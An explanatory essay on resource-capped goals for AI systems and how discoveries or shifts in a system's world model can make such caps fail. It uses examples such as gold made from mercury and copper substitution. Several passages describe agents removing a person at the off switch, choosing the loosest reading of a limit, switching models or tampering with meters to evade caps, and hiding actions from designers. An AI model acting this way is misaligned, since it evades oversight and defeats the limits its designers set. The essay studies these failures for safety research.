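# Goals and limits written in terms of physical resources, and what happens when an AI system's picture of physics changes

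## What is a resource-denominated goal, and why would anyone give one to an AI system?

A resource-denominated goal is an objective or constraint that a designer states as an amount of a named material, energy carrier, stock or other input. Examples are "use at most 10 kilograms of steel", "keep 500 tonnes of gold in the reserve" and "produce as much hydrogen as possible". People often set goals like these for one another, as in fuel rations, fishing quotas and project budgets. Such goals come up in AI safety because a sufficiently capable system would choose its own plans and methods, and its designers would want some assurance about how much it will consume. But every such goal depends on a theory of what steel, gold or energy is, and a capable system may come to use a different theory from the one its designers had in mind. Most of the evidence on this question is argument and analogy,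 with few experiments.

### Why a small task does not keep the spending small

According to Arbital's *Limited AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, a general AI system that carries out tasks of limited scope can be safer than one that acts on its own account, partly because such tasks may need only limited material and cognitive powers. Giving a system a modest task is the obvious way to keep its consumption down, but the system may still use more resources than the task needs.

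Commenters on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, argued over this gap in 2010. A user named XiXiDu had posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, which questioned the evidence behind the warnings of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research charity. One commenter, utilitymonster, asked how much of the danger would go away if designers gave an AI system modest goals, or built it as a satisficer (an agent that settles for good enough) instead of a maximiser. Another, wedrifid, replied that even an easy request becomes dangerous when something gets in the way, because the system will most likely remove the obstacle and carry on. The obstacle could be a person who might press the off switch.

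Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for one steel bracket that weighs 200 grams. Normally the system orders a strip of steel, bends it and stops. But if the supplier has run out, the system tries a second supplier, then charters a lorry to fetch steel from abroad, then looks into smelting its own. Each step is a sensible way to get the same 200 grams, and the request doesn't specify when to give up.

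A system's resource use can also keep growing when nothing obstructs its task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example in *Superintelligence* (2014) of a system whose task is to make exactly one million paperclips. The system can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, since it may have hallucinated the paperclips or its memories of making them may be false. As long as it gives those possibilities any probability, checking further and building equipment to check with may have a higher expected value for it than halting.

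In a toy model, the outcome is worth 1 if the bracket exists and 0 if it does not, and each unit of resources halves the remaining chance of failure. The chance of success after r units is then p(r) = 1 − 2^(−r). Ten units leave a failure chance of about one in a thousand, twenty units about one in a million, and thirty about one in a billion. Because p(r) rises with every further unit, an agent that values only the outcome has no reason to stop. Satisficing does not rule out excess use, because an agent told to reach 99 per cent needs only seven units but would not violate its instructions by using seven thousand.

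This argument describes an idealised agent, not an observed machine, and it assumes that the objective contains only the task. If the objective also includes a fixed penalty for each unit of resources, the agent stops when the penalty for one more unit exceeds the value of the extra certainty, and if it includes a ceiling, the agent stops there. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to write resources into the goal.

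### A budget of 10 kilograms, 10 megajoules and $1,000

One participant in the thread, soreff, agreed with wedrifid that the size of a goal doesn't directly limit the resources that go into it, and suggested limiting what the system may use up in pursuing the goal: at most 10 kilograms of matter, at most 10 megajoules of energy, no human lives, and nothing with a market value of more than $1,000. Ten megajoules is about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, roughly the energy in one adult's food for a day.

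The attraction of such a budget is considerable. Its author does not have to write down everything that people care about, a task nobody knows how to finish. It is enough to name a few quantities that most dangerous plans would consume in bulk, and people already own scales, meters and price lists for them. The same budget can also accompany very different tasks. In the toy calculation, a ceiling of ten units halts the agent at ten, whatever obstacles it meets. (It does not make the agent thrifty: this agent will spend all ten every time, even where three would have satisfied its owner.)

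The proposal assumes that a designer can install the ceiling. Another commenter in the same thread, timtyler, thought that one could limit space, time or material resources in this way, given control over the agent's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. LucasSloan thought that control was the hardest part of the project, because nobody yet knew how to reliably give such a system any goal.

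Even with the ceiling in place, soreff expected the system to think of something to use up that whoever wrote the list had not anticipated. The comment gives no example, but an orbital slot, a band of radio frequencies, or the patience of the people who answer the system's messages would fit. None of these can be measured with a scale or an electricity meter, and only some have a market price. Corporations pose a similar problem, soreff added, though they at least operate on human timescales, which presumably gives legislators time to lengthen the list.

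Existing optimisation software mostly avoids this difficulty because, as soreff explains, its makers let it try only certain actions and resources. A program for designing electronic circuits may adjust the widths of transistors, but it will not break into the production line's controls and change the settings there. Such a program works under a closed list, which forbids every input except those named, whereas the budget of kilograms, megajoules and dollars is an open list, which permits every input it does not name. A closed list is much harder to write for a system that can send any message to any place, since each message may lead to the use of some further resource.

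Limiting what a system can do, rather than what it may consume, has its own problems. An Arbital entry points out that a general system has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so a designer can't just build the two at different levels of ability. The entry also warns that more material and cognitive power is useful for nearly every goal, so a designer would presumably have to counter the incentive to acquire it in every part of the system. It lists related ideas such as taskishness, which means that the system tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation, and low impact, which means penalising large-scale effects (an impact measure) instead of counting inputs. A budget in kilograms looks more concrete than these.

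### What a limit has to specify

A limit of "10 megajoules" is less concrete than it looks because it is incomplete. A complete limit needs a resource term, a quantity with a unit, an accounting boundary and a method of measurement.

The resource term is the word or variable that names the resource, such as "matter", "energy" or "gold". In a written instruction, people who share a language and a trade will mostly agree on what the word covers. Inside an AI system, the term has to be a variable, or a computation over variables, that yields a number for each outcome the system considers.

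Read literally, the original comment's ban on using up anything with a market value above $1,000 applies to each item separately. The system could consume a thousand items worth $999 each, or $999,000 in total, without violating it. Most readers will assume that soreff meant a total, but a formal goal would have to state that explicitly.

An accounting boundary fixes the region, the period and the set of actors whose resource use counts. If a system with an energy cap draws 10 megajoules from a wall socket, and the power station turns two-fifths of its fuel's heat into electricity, the station burns 25 megajoules of fuel to supply it. Whether the system has kept to its cap depends on whether the boundary includes the power station. As timtyler observed in the thread, an agent could also set up minions and "forget" to switch them off. If the boundary includes only the original machine, the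 minions can use any amount without putting the agent over its limit. The period matters too, since a cap of 10 megajoules for one bracket is very different from a cap of 10 megajoules an hour for as long as the factory stands.

The use of matter is hard to measure because ordinary manufacturing does not make mass disappear. The steel in the bracket weighs as much after bending as before, and cooling water may return to the river only a little warmer. "Using up" 10 kilograms must therefore mean something like making 10 kilograms unavailable for other purposes, which no scale can measure. Energy is easier to meter, but a meter measures consumption only after it happens. To choose between plans, the system has to forecast what each would use, and it bases this forecast on its own picture of the world. An outside instrument can detect an overrun or cut the power, but it has no effect on what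 the system counts as energy while planning.

Resource-denominated goals also take different forms. The budget above caps use. If u is the total consumed and Q the allowance, it requires u ≤ Q. A goal can instead protect a stock, such as the gold in a vault or the water in an aquifer, by requiring that the amount S never fall below Q. Or it can require the system to make S as large as possible. The form matters once the meaning of the resource term is in doubt, because it determines which errors benefit the agent. An agent under a cap on gold gains when less of what it consumes counts as gold. An agent that must preserve a stock of gold gains when more things count, since it can then replace the bullion it has spent with a cheap substitute. An agent that must maximise the stock gains from whichever reading lets the cheapest material within reach count as gold.

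### World models, ontologies and shifts

A system's world model is the internal account of what exists and how it changes that the system uses to make forecasts. The kinds of things and states in the model make up its ontology. A warehouse robot might need only an ontology of shelves, boxes, labels, positions and weights. In that ontology, a cap on steel is simple to state. The robot keeps the total weight of the boxes labeled "steel" that it empties below 10 kilograms.

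Suppose the robot opens a box labelled aluminium and finds 12 kilograms of steel inside. This is ordinary new information. The system corrects one label and raises its estimate of the steel in the building by 12 kilograms. The cap works as before, because the system's picture of the building still contains boxes, labels and weights.

Suppose instead that the system takes on manufacturing work and replaces its model of labelled boxes with a model of atoms and the bonds between them, which predicts far better how parts bend, crack and rust. This is an ontological shift, a change in the kinds of things that the world model contains. The new model has iron atoms, carbon atoms and their positions, but no entry for "steel". Steel is a family of alloys, mostly iron with a little carbon, and convention sets its boundaries. Some person or procedure has to decide how much carbon is too much, whether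 surface rust still counts, and whether a few thousand stray atoms on a workbench belong in the total. The old rule doesn't settle these questions because it referred only to labels. In a 2011 paper, Peter de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for the predicament of an agent whose goals refer to a discarded ontology.

The shift in this example happened only in the system's model, because a finer description gave better predictions. Chemists had long known about atoms, and the engineer who wrote the cap knew about them too, so no discovery was needed. A shift can also occur without any change of physical scale, for instance when further training leads a system to sort the same stockroom by what each part is good for instead of what it is made of. New physics is the most dramatic source of ontological shifts, but better modelling may produce them much sooner. A designer could try to prevent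 them by freezing the ontology, but this would make the robot much less useful, because it would have to plan its manufacturing using only shelves, boxes, labels, positions and weights.

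## In what ways can a discovery make a resource limit fail?

A limit on a resource such as steel can fail in two ways when the AI system it constrains makes a discovery. In a reference failure, the resource term no longer refers to anything definite in the system's new world model. In a proxy failure, the term still refers clearly, but limiting the resource no longer protects what the designer cared about. The two failures need different repairs, and a designer who has fixed one may easily believe that both are fixed.

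### When the term loses its reference

A discovery can show that a resource term refers to nothing, because no object in the new model fits the old description. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning fuel released a substance called phlogiston, so one of them might have limited a furnace to releasing 5 kilograms of it a day. The oxygen theory that replaced theirs contains no phlogiston, so nobody can say how much of it a furnace gives off.

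A discovery can also leave the limit's term with several equally good interpretations that give different totals. Jade was thought to be one mineral until a nineteenth-century mineralogist found that the name covered two, jadeite and nephrite. A cap of 10 kilograms of jade might now apply to one of them, to both together, or to each separately.

A discovery can also widen a term until it covers every object. Suppose a designer forbids a system from disturbing more than 10 kilograms of matter, and the system later adopts a model that includes gravity. Under that model, moving a spanner very slightly disturbs the whole planet, so every plan that moves anything breaks the limit. The term "matter disturbed" can no longer separate one plan from another, though it arguably still refers to something definite, namely everything.

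A resource limit can also fail because the terms that define its accounting boundary fail. If it is unclear whose use counts, the total is undefined. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, which came from another AI agent, not a human. An energy budget for "the system" would have needed a rule about which of those agents counted. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of why it is hard to theorise about agents that are part of their own environment, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise a similar problem for an agent with copies of itself in the world. The agent may think it controls one robot or several, depending on where it draws the boundary around "yourself".

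A change of physics can leave a whole goal undefined in the same way. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the agent has to work out what its goal means before it can plan.

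Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, works through a smaller case. The environment has three hidden variables, each true or false, and the agent can observe two of them. The agent scores 1 whenever its action matches the variable it cannot observe. The designer writes the description "the variable it cannot observe" before the agent has learned any model, and the agent must later match it to something in the model it learns. In this example, exactly one variable fits. If the model had no unobserved variable, or several, the goal would have no single match, and Hibbard expects that the agent would either fail or keep learning to try to find one. He thinks that people who build agents for the physical world will usually know enough to write descriptions that fit. That is reasonable for known objects, but less so for physics that nobody has discovered yet.

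Demski and Garrabrant point out that everything people value seems to belong to high-level descriptions of the world, such as those involving tables and chairs, so people can keep their values when their understanding of physics changes. A cap on steel bars may survive in the same way if the system keeps a model of bars alongside its model of atoms, though the two models will not match perfectly and may contradict each other. Limits on "matter" or "energy" are probably more likely to fail than limits on "steel bars", because matter and energy are concepts within the physics that is changing.

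### When the term still refers but the limit fails

A limit on gold, copper or joules can stop working even while the resource itself stays well defined. This can happen when the system learns to make the resource from inputs that the limit does not count. For example, a system that must keep 500 tonnes of gold in reserve might learn to make gold from mercury. It could then spend the gold and replace it, and the reserve would no longer preserve anything scarce.

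A limit on a resource can fail when the system finds a substitute that does the same job, because the system can then cause similar harm while using none of the limited resource. Suppose a designer caps copper use to protect the valley around a copper mine, and the system switches to aluminium wire. The cap protects that valley, but mining bauxite to make the aluminium ruins another.

A discovery can also change how much useful work a resource yields. If a quantity r of the resource yields k × r units of useful work, raising k loosens the limit even though r stays the same. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that computation per joule could improve about 200-fold within the current paradigm. A budget of 10 megajoules would then allow as much computation as 2 gigajoules does today.

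Now suppose the designer has a flawless dictionary, which gives the correct amount of copper for every state in every model the system will ever use, so reference failure is no longer possible. Let C(s) be the copper used in outcome s, and H(s) the damage to the countryside. The designer chose a cap B because every plan known at the time with C(s) ≤ B also kept H(s) acceptable to the designer. The dictionary ensures that C(s) is correct, but the link between C and H may not hold for plans that nobody had thought of. The aluminium plan has C = 0 and a large H, and measuring copper more accurately changes neither number.

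De Blanc considers a proposal rather like this dictionary, which is to define a goal entirely in terms of the agent's percepts, the signals that reach it, because the set of possible signals stays the same when the ontology changes. A resource limit of this kind could require that the meter never show more than 10 megajoules. It would still refer to the same signals however physics changed. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a signal is only a proxy for those.

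*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a grid world in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, and it collects the most reward by filling its view with them. Similarly, an agent whose energy cap relies on a meter could stop the meter or draw power from a source the meter doesn't measure.

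Hibbard's remedy is to define the goal over the learned model instead of the observations. In his example, the agent then does worse if it corrupts its observations, because it needs good ones to estimate the hidden variable. He shows this for simple examples, not for agents in general. The remedy also brings back the risk of reference failure, because the designer's description has to match the learned model.

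Proxy failures are cases of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises for it. Demski and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind the law, two of which fit resource limits especially well. One is the extremal kind, in which strong optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the measure tracked the goal, often with little warning. For example, a cap on copper use could seem sound through years of ordinary wiring jobs, then fail on the first job where it was practical to use aluminium instead.

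In the causal kind, the measure and the goal were correlated for some reason other than the measure affecting the goal. A factory's electricity use may track its pollution only because both rise with the number of shifts. A system that meets an electricity cap by burning coal for heat will not make the air cleaner. The other two kinds are the shortfall that comes from selecting on any imperfect measure, and deliberate manipulation by other agents. New technology probably causes mostly the extremal kind, since it makes plans possible in a range that nobody had checked.

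### What the system does when the limit has no value

A capped goal has the form "maximise U(s) subject to C(s) ≤ B", where U(s) scores the outcome for the task, C(s) is the amount of the resource used and B is the budget. In *Math for AI safety*, an agent's world model includes a transition rule T(z′ | z, a), which gives the probability that action a turns state z into state z′. If the world does not obey this rule, the agent can learn a better one, perhaps over states of a different kind.

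The learning process supplies T for the new states, because observations can correct T's predictions. C makes no predictions, so observations can't extend it beyond the old states on which the designer defined it. For simplicity, suppose that U carries over, for instance because the customer still counts brackets. The software still has to return some value for C when it compares plans, and there are three obvious defaults.

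If C counts as zero, every new state is within the limit and the agent maximises U as if there were no limit. This can easily happen by accident in software, since a routine that adds up all the entries labelled "steel" returns zero when it finds none. If C is missing for only some of the states, the agent has a reason to steer towards them, because nothing it consumes there counts towards the limit.

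If C counts as infinite, no new state is within budget and the agent has no permitted plan. This can happen before the discovery is confirmed. If the limit applies to expected consumption and the agent gives the new theory a probability of one in a billion, the agent is already over budget, because one billionth of infinity is still infinity. Switching itself off isn't permitted either, because being switched off is also a state in the new model and its consumption is infinite too. What the agent does next depends on how its software handles having no permitted plan.

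If C keeps its last known value, the outcome depends on what that value was when the model changed. If the agent had used 6 of its 10 kilograms, C will be 6 kilograms for every later plan, whatever the plan consumes, so the agent has no effective limit. If C was 11 kilograms, the agent can do nothing. This default therefore behaves like one of the other two, and an agent that controls when it updates its model can do so while C is low. A variant keeps the last known rate, say 200 grams per bracket. The total then rises with output, but the limit has become a cap on the number of brackets, and the total will be wrong as soon as the system makes them some other way.

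People have disagreed about whether paralysis is the safest of these outcomes. Stuart Armstrong graded the possibilities by danger in a 2011 post, *AI ontology crises: an informal typology*, which appears on LessWrong's *ontological crisis* page. He was writing about an agent's whole goal, not just a limit. He saw no danger in an agent that could make no sense of the world, but he thought this very unlikely because the agent's own reasoning would have produced the new model. He saw little danger in an agent whose goal was so scrambled that nothing it did affected the score, because it would most likely do nothing.

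Armstrong rated the danger very high if the agent could still affect its scrambled score, although its strange behaviour might alert people to the problem. He thought the most dangerous case was a new goal that resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to notice. He rated a goal with only a little noise as slightly less dangerous, since some of the built-in precautions might still work.

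Commenters doubted that the agent in the low-danger case would stay inactive. It might gather resources to find out whether its score was truly beyond its influence, or a subordinate part, such as the routine that manages memory, might keep running and end up directing the agent's behaviour. None of this rests on experiments. The typology's point about noise is probably more useful to a designer, because a limit that returns 8 kilograms instead of 14 may go unnoticed for a long time, whereas somebody will notice one that returns infinity.

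### How a search finds the loosest reading

More often, the term will have several possible values in the new model instead of none. Suppose the cap of 10 kilograms of steel applies to a workshop that makes 200-gram brackets. The system now models atoms, and three readings of "steel" seem admissible: any iron-based metal, iron with at most 2 per cent carbon, or metal that the workshop bought as steel. The plans and numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

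| Plan | Brackets made | Any iron-based metal | Iron with at most 2% carbon | Metal bought as steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy steel strip | 20 | 4 kg | 4 kg | 4 kg |
| Buy some strip and cast the rest in iron | 60 | 12 kg | 4 kg | 4 kg |
| Melt down scrapped steel car bodies | 200 | 40 kg | 40 kg | 0 kg |
| Most brackets allowed under a 10 kg cap | | 20 | 60 | 200 |

An agent that maximises brackets and may also choose the reading will choose "metal bought as steel" and make 200. The reading is one more thing it can vary in its search for the highest U, so it can do this without being hostile to the limit. If it may pick a different reading for each plan, the resource use counted against the limit is the smallest of the three, min(C₁, C₂, C₃), so the agent can use any plan that at least one reading allows. Adding another admissible reading can only loosen the limit or leave it unchanged.

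The designer can reverse this by requiring a plan to satisfy all the readings. The limit then applies to the largest amount that any reading gives, which allows 20 brackets. But a single very wide reading, like the one on which moving a spanner disturbs the planet, would rule out every plan. Averaging the three readings gives about 6.7 kilograms for the mixed plan and 26.7 for the scrap plan, so the agent could make 60 brackets. That result depends on weighting the readings equally, which is a choice somebody has to make.

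All of this assumes that the choice of reading is part of the search. If a fixed procedure picks the reading without using U, the agent cannot search for a favourable one. The procedure may still pick a bad reading, but it is not biased towards the one that allows the most brackets.

A system could also loosen its limit by changing its model. Suppose two models make the same predictions about anything an agent can test, such as how brackets bend and rust, but one sorts metal by its iron content and the other by its purchase record. An agent that always scores itself by its current model can expect 20 brackets with the iron model and 200 with the purchase model, so it gains 180 by switching, with no loss of accuracy that it could detect. Demski and Garrabrant sketch a deliberately crude design in which one part of an agent forms beliefs and another uses them to track how well it is doing.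 If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first.

This argument works only for certain agents. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compare agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with whatever function it will hold by then. They prove that such an agent does best by installing a function that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1. A "realistic" agent judges the future with its present function and accounts for how a rewrite would change its later behaviour. They prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, it will still act optimally by its original function after any rewrite it makes. By the same reasoning, an agent that assessed the purchase model with its present iron model would foresee 40 kilograms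 of steel going into the furnace and would refuse to switch.

Those proofs hold the agent's beliefs fixed, so they apply to changes of world model only by analogy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* covers a closer case, where the reward depends directly on the agent's beliefs. One predictive model might represent 90 per cent confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that takes these numbers as input would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, even though nothing in the environment had changed.

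An agent that foresees that a new model of physics will make its resource limit fail may try to keep its old model, which could mean rejecting a more accurate one. An agent has no incentive to influence its later model if it plans as if its current model will keep choosing its actions, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. However, further training can still replace the model, and the limit will then be applied incorrectly to the new one even if the agent did nothing to cause this.

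### Would a system that understood its designers exploit the gap?

A system able to revise its own picture of physics would presumably know that its designers never meant "metal bought as steel", but that knowledge would not bind it to what they did mean. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its designer intends it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1 forever. It uses the command, however well it understands the designer, because its utility function counts only reward.

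Knowledge about the designers goes into the world model, and it can affect the choice of plan only through U and C, neither of which mentions designers. It may matter indirectly if the agent expects the designers to object to the car bodies, but the agent could avoid that objection just as well by hiding the car bodies as by leaving them alone. This argument depends on a limit that somebody has written separately and fixed. If training has taught a system to follow instructions as people mean them, its goal already refers to their intent, at least roughly, and the reply has more force.

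If a goal refers to what the designers intended, the three readings are hypotheses about that intent rather than options for the agent to choose from. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms of whatever the designers meant by "steel", and the agent gives the readings in the table probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, from left to right. The scrap plan then has a 90 per cent chance of breaking the limit. Choosing the third reading doesn't improve those odds, because it doesn't change what the designers meant, so the agent can gain only by finding out what that was.

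*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* formalizes this as "direct learning", in which the reward depends on the user's actual preferences and whatever the user supplies serves as evidence about them. The agent's only instrumental goal for that evidence is to make it more informative, provided that the evidence affects the world only through the agent, gives no information about how the world works, and does not directly affect the reward.

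A goal that refers to what the designers meant by a word deals only with reference failure. An agent that knows exactly what they meant by "copper" can still string aluminium wire instead. The goal covers the aluminium too if it refers to why the designers set the cap. But the number of kilograms is then just one piece of evidence about their purpose, and they largely lose the advantage of a budget, which was that nobody had to spell the purpose out.

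The conclusions of direct learning are very sensitive to the agent's prior beliefs about the user and to the rule that links evidence to preferences. The designer has to supply that rule, because the agent never observes the preferences and so cannot learn the rule from data. An agent with a bad rule may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative, and even an agent with a good rule might forcibly interrogate the user.

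Demski and Garrabrant compare a capable helper to someone trying to serve a toddler's goals. The helper may see that the toddler's ontology makes no sense and that the right questions can make the toddler seem to want almost anything. Designers could be in a position like the toddler's after an ontological shift. An engineer who has never thought about melting down car bodies may have no settled view on whether they count, and the answer could depend on how the system words the question.

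## What happens to a limit on a material that can be made or replaced?

Convention determines which alloys count as steel, but an atom is gold if its nucleus has 79 protons. A system that adopts a new physics will probably still be able to identify such atoms, so a cap of 100 tonnes on gold use should be about as safe from reference failure as a limit on a material can be. Proxy failure is still possible, because a system may learn to make gold or to do without it.

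### Gold from mercury

*Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi, 2025) proposes making gold inside a fusion power station. When a fast neutron strikes a nucleus of mercury-198, two neutrons leave and the nucleus becomes mercury-197, which has a half-life of about 64 hours. Mercury-197 decays by capturing one of its own electrons, which turns one of its 80 protons into a neutron and produces gold-197, the only stable isotope of gold. The first step needs a neutron with at least about 9 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. Neutrons from uranium fission mostly have far less, but the fusion of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases neutrons of 14.1 MeV.

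The gold would be a by-product of breeding tritium, which a deuterium-tritium reactor must do anyway by letting neutrons react with lithium. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons are always lost, so designers surround the plasma with a material that multiplies them, usually beryllium, lead or lithium. Mercury can also multiply neutrons. Earlier studies, which concentrated on slow neutrons, had predicted about 200 kilograms of gold a year per gigawatt of heat, while Rutkowski and colleagues predict about 2,000. The tenfold increase came from choosing a different reaction and required no new physics.

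In simulation, their reference design, a reactor that produces 1,500 megawatts of heat, makes 2,953 kilograms of gold a year and still breeds 1.19 tritium nuclei for each one it burns. At that rate, one plant would take 34 years to make 100 tonnes of gold, and it needs 622 tonnes of mercury-198 to start. *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (2026) gives the production rate from an initial mass m₀ of mercury-198 as (197/198) × m₀ × Γ × e^(−Γt), where Γ is the fraction of the remaining atoms converted per unit of time. In the reference design Γ is about 0.5 per cent a year, so half of the original mercury would become gold in roughly 145 years.

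Three employees of Marathon Fusion, a company that hopes to profit from the idea, wrote the 2025 preprint. They simulated a reactor running at full power all year and filled with mercury enriched to 90 per cent mercury-198, an isotope that makes up only 10 per cent of natural mercury. They name two main technical problems: separating the isotopes on a large scale, and finding structural materials that can withstand hot mercury and lithium. They estimate that existing stockpiles and waste could supply 1,400 tonnes of mercury-198 over ten years, enough to fill only two reactors of the reference design, though they expect more compact designs to need far less. The gold would be slightly radioactive. US rules would stop treating it as radioactive cargo after about 14 years, and a troy ounce would be less radioactive than a banana after nearly 18.

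There has been little independent comment. Ahmed Diallo, a plasma physicist at a US national laboratory, thought the proposal looked great on paper, according to ITC.ua's *Fusion startup has learned to make gold from mercury profitably*, but no journal had reviewed it at that point. In October 2026 the company announced that it had used fusion neutrons to make stable gold from mercury, at ten times a record set by the European physics laboratory CERN. It did not disclose how much gold it had made, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco startup Marathon Fusion claims it has turned mercury into gold*. The company published gamma-ray spectra, which can identify isotopes, but Business Today's *Mercury to gold* points out that the spectra alone do not establish the quantity or purity of the gold or the efficiency of the process, and that the result still needs independent confirmation.

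CERN's record for making gold is very small. Its Large Hadron Collider makes gold by accident when two lead nuclei narrowly miss each other and the electromagnetic pulse knocks three protons out of one of them. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* reports that the collider's four main experiments created about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, or 29 trillionths of a gram. Each nucleus lasted a tiny fraction of a second before it hit the equipment and broke up. The peak rate at the ALICE experiment is about 89,000 nuclei a second. If the company meant that rate, ten times the record would be 9 billionths of a gram a year. The simulated reactor would make about 300 trillion times that amount.

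A system with a good model of nuclear physics would know from the start that gold can be made, but it would have no reason to make any at the rate CERN produces it. The cap weakens only when making gold becomes cheap. A designer who wants a warning should watch the cost of transmutation, since physicists have long known it is possible.

### What counts towards the 100 tonnes

Suppose the system manufactures electrical contacts with gold plating so thin that nobody will ever recover it. It mines 80 tonnes of gold, makes another 150 tonnes from mercury, uses 200 tonnes as plating and stores the remaining 30. The instruction is only that it may use 100 tonnes of gold, and there are at least four ways to calculate how much it has used.

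| What the cap counts | Amount | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gold mined | 80 t | Allowed |
| Gold consumed, meaning put beyond recovery | 200 t | Forbidden |
| Net change in recoverable gold, in the ground or in storage | Loss of 50 t | Allowed |
| Gold in existence | All the gold on Earth | Forbidden, like every other plan |

A cap on "gold in existence" would not work, since the world's mines produced 3,300 tonnes in 2024 alone. A rule that the total must never fall would be little better. Plating scatters gold atoms without destroying them, so this plan raises the total by 150 tonnes, and the rule would allow any amount of waste.

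The other three measures gave fairly similar figures while gold came only out of the ground, because anyone who used 2,000 tonnes for plating had to mine it or take it from existing stocks. A system that makes all 2,000 tonnes from mercury has mined nothing and caused no net loss, but has consumed twenty times its allowance. The right measure depends on why the designer wanted a cap. If the aim was to protect rivers near gold mines, "gold mined" still works. If the aim was to leave enough gold for other people, the net change is the better measure. If the aim was to limit how much the system does overall, only "gold consumed" still works, and only until the system finds another metal for the plating. None of the four measures counts the mercury, which is toxic and is needed in hundreds of tonnes for the reference design.

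Even a well-chosen measure needs a rule for when material starts to count. After a simulated year, the reactor contains 31 kilograms of mercury-197, nearly all of which will become gold within two weeks. If the owners let all their gold cool for 17.7 years, each plant will eventually have about 52 tonnes in storage. If a system has two plants and may hold at most 100 tonnes of gold, it is then over the limit if cooling gold counts, but well under it if gold counts only once people can handle it freely.

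### Can copper run out?

Nobody seems close to making copper by the tonne in a reactor, but the economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that the quantity of copper that will ever be available to people is not finite, because nobody could count it even in principle. He wrote that "copper" has no settled economic definition, and that people may find ways to create copper, or something that does the same job, from other materials. A chapter of the book's later edition, *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*, adds that people would not agree on whether to include the copper salts dissolved in the sea. There is no single official number either. An article in Reason, an American magazine, cites US Geological Survey figures of 830 million tonnes of copper in known reserves, 2.1 billion tonnes in identified resources and an estimated 3.5 billion tonnes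 still undiscovered.

Herman Daly, an economist who favoured limits to growth, attacked this reasoning in a review of the book. McDonagh's *A Reply to Herman Daly's criticism of Julian Simon's The Ultimate Resource* reprints the review in order to rebut it. Daly's main objection was that even if there are infinitely many places to draw the line between copper and everything else, this does not make the amount of copper infinite. If someone pours seven gallons of oil into the seven seas, they can no longer count the gallons, but there are still seven. He also complained that Simon never said at what cost one material could replace another, which matters because a substitute that costs a thousand times as much is little help to anyone who needs wire.

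McDonagh replies that Simon was distinguishing physical copper, which people can weigh, from economic copper, which they can't, because they can reuse the same metal and keep finding new uses for it. Simon's Cato Institute article, *Natural Resources Aren't Finite*, supports this reading, since its claim is about the services people get from copper. On this reading, the two sides are mostly talking about different quantities. Daly is right about atoms, and a cap in kilograms limits how many of them a system uses, but not the services it gets from them. The growth in services per kilogram that Simon welcomed is therefore a problem for a designer who hoped a cap on copper would limit what the system could do.

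Daly also accused Simon of switching measures to suit his argument. Simon judged the scarcity of minerals by their price, which had fallen, but judged the scarcity of timber by how much was growing, because its price had risen. An agent that looks for the loosest reading of its limit does much the same thing. Even for metals, prices are not a steady guide to scarcity. Simon won a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of copper and four other metals would not rise between 1980 and 1990, but Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* describes a later analysis in which Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

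### The materials that are hardest to replace

*The Age of Substitutability* (Goeller and Weinberg, 1978; first published in *Science* in 1976) is the best-known attempt to work out how far substitution can go. Its principle of "infinite" substitutability holds that society could live on inexhaustible or nearly inexhaustible minerals with relatively little loss of living standard, relying largely on glass, plastic, wood, cement, iron, aluminium and magnesium. Goeller and Weinberg made three exceptions: phosphorus, a few trace elements that farming needs, and fossil fuels, which they valued as a source of reduced carbon and hydrogen.

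Simon cited the paper in support of unlimited growth, but Daly objected that it assumed no growth at all, because it described a steady state with 2.5 times the population and 12 times the energy use of the day. Robert Ayres, a physicist who writes on economics, says in *On the Practical Limits of Substitution* that economists have tended to assume, largely for convenience, that people can improve every technology and overcome every barrier. He doubts this assumption but grants that it fits lighting very well, which went from torches dipped in animal fat through candles, oil lamps and gaslight to fluorescent tubes. A cap on animal fat would therefore not have limited the amount of light.

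Goeller and Weinberg thought that, with three exceptions, abundant materials could replace scarce ones as long as there was enough energy, which they called the ultimate raw material. If they were right, caps on most of the scarce metals would do little to restrain a system with plenty of energy. A cap on one of the exceptions might still be effective. All crops need phosphorus, for example, so a cap on it would limit how much food a system could grow. But the list of exceptions reflects human needs, and a system whose task is to run computers could ignore a phosphorus cap almost entirely.

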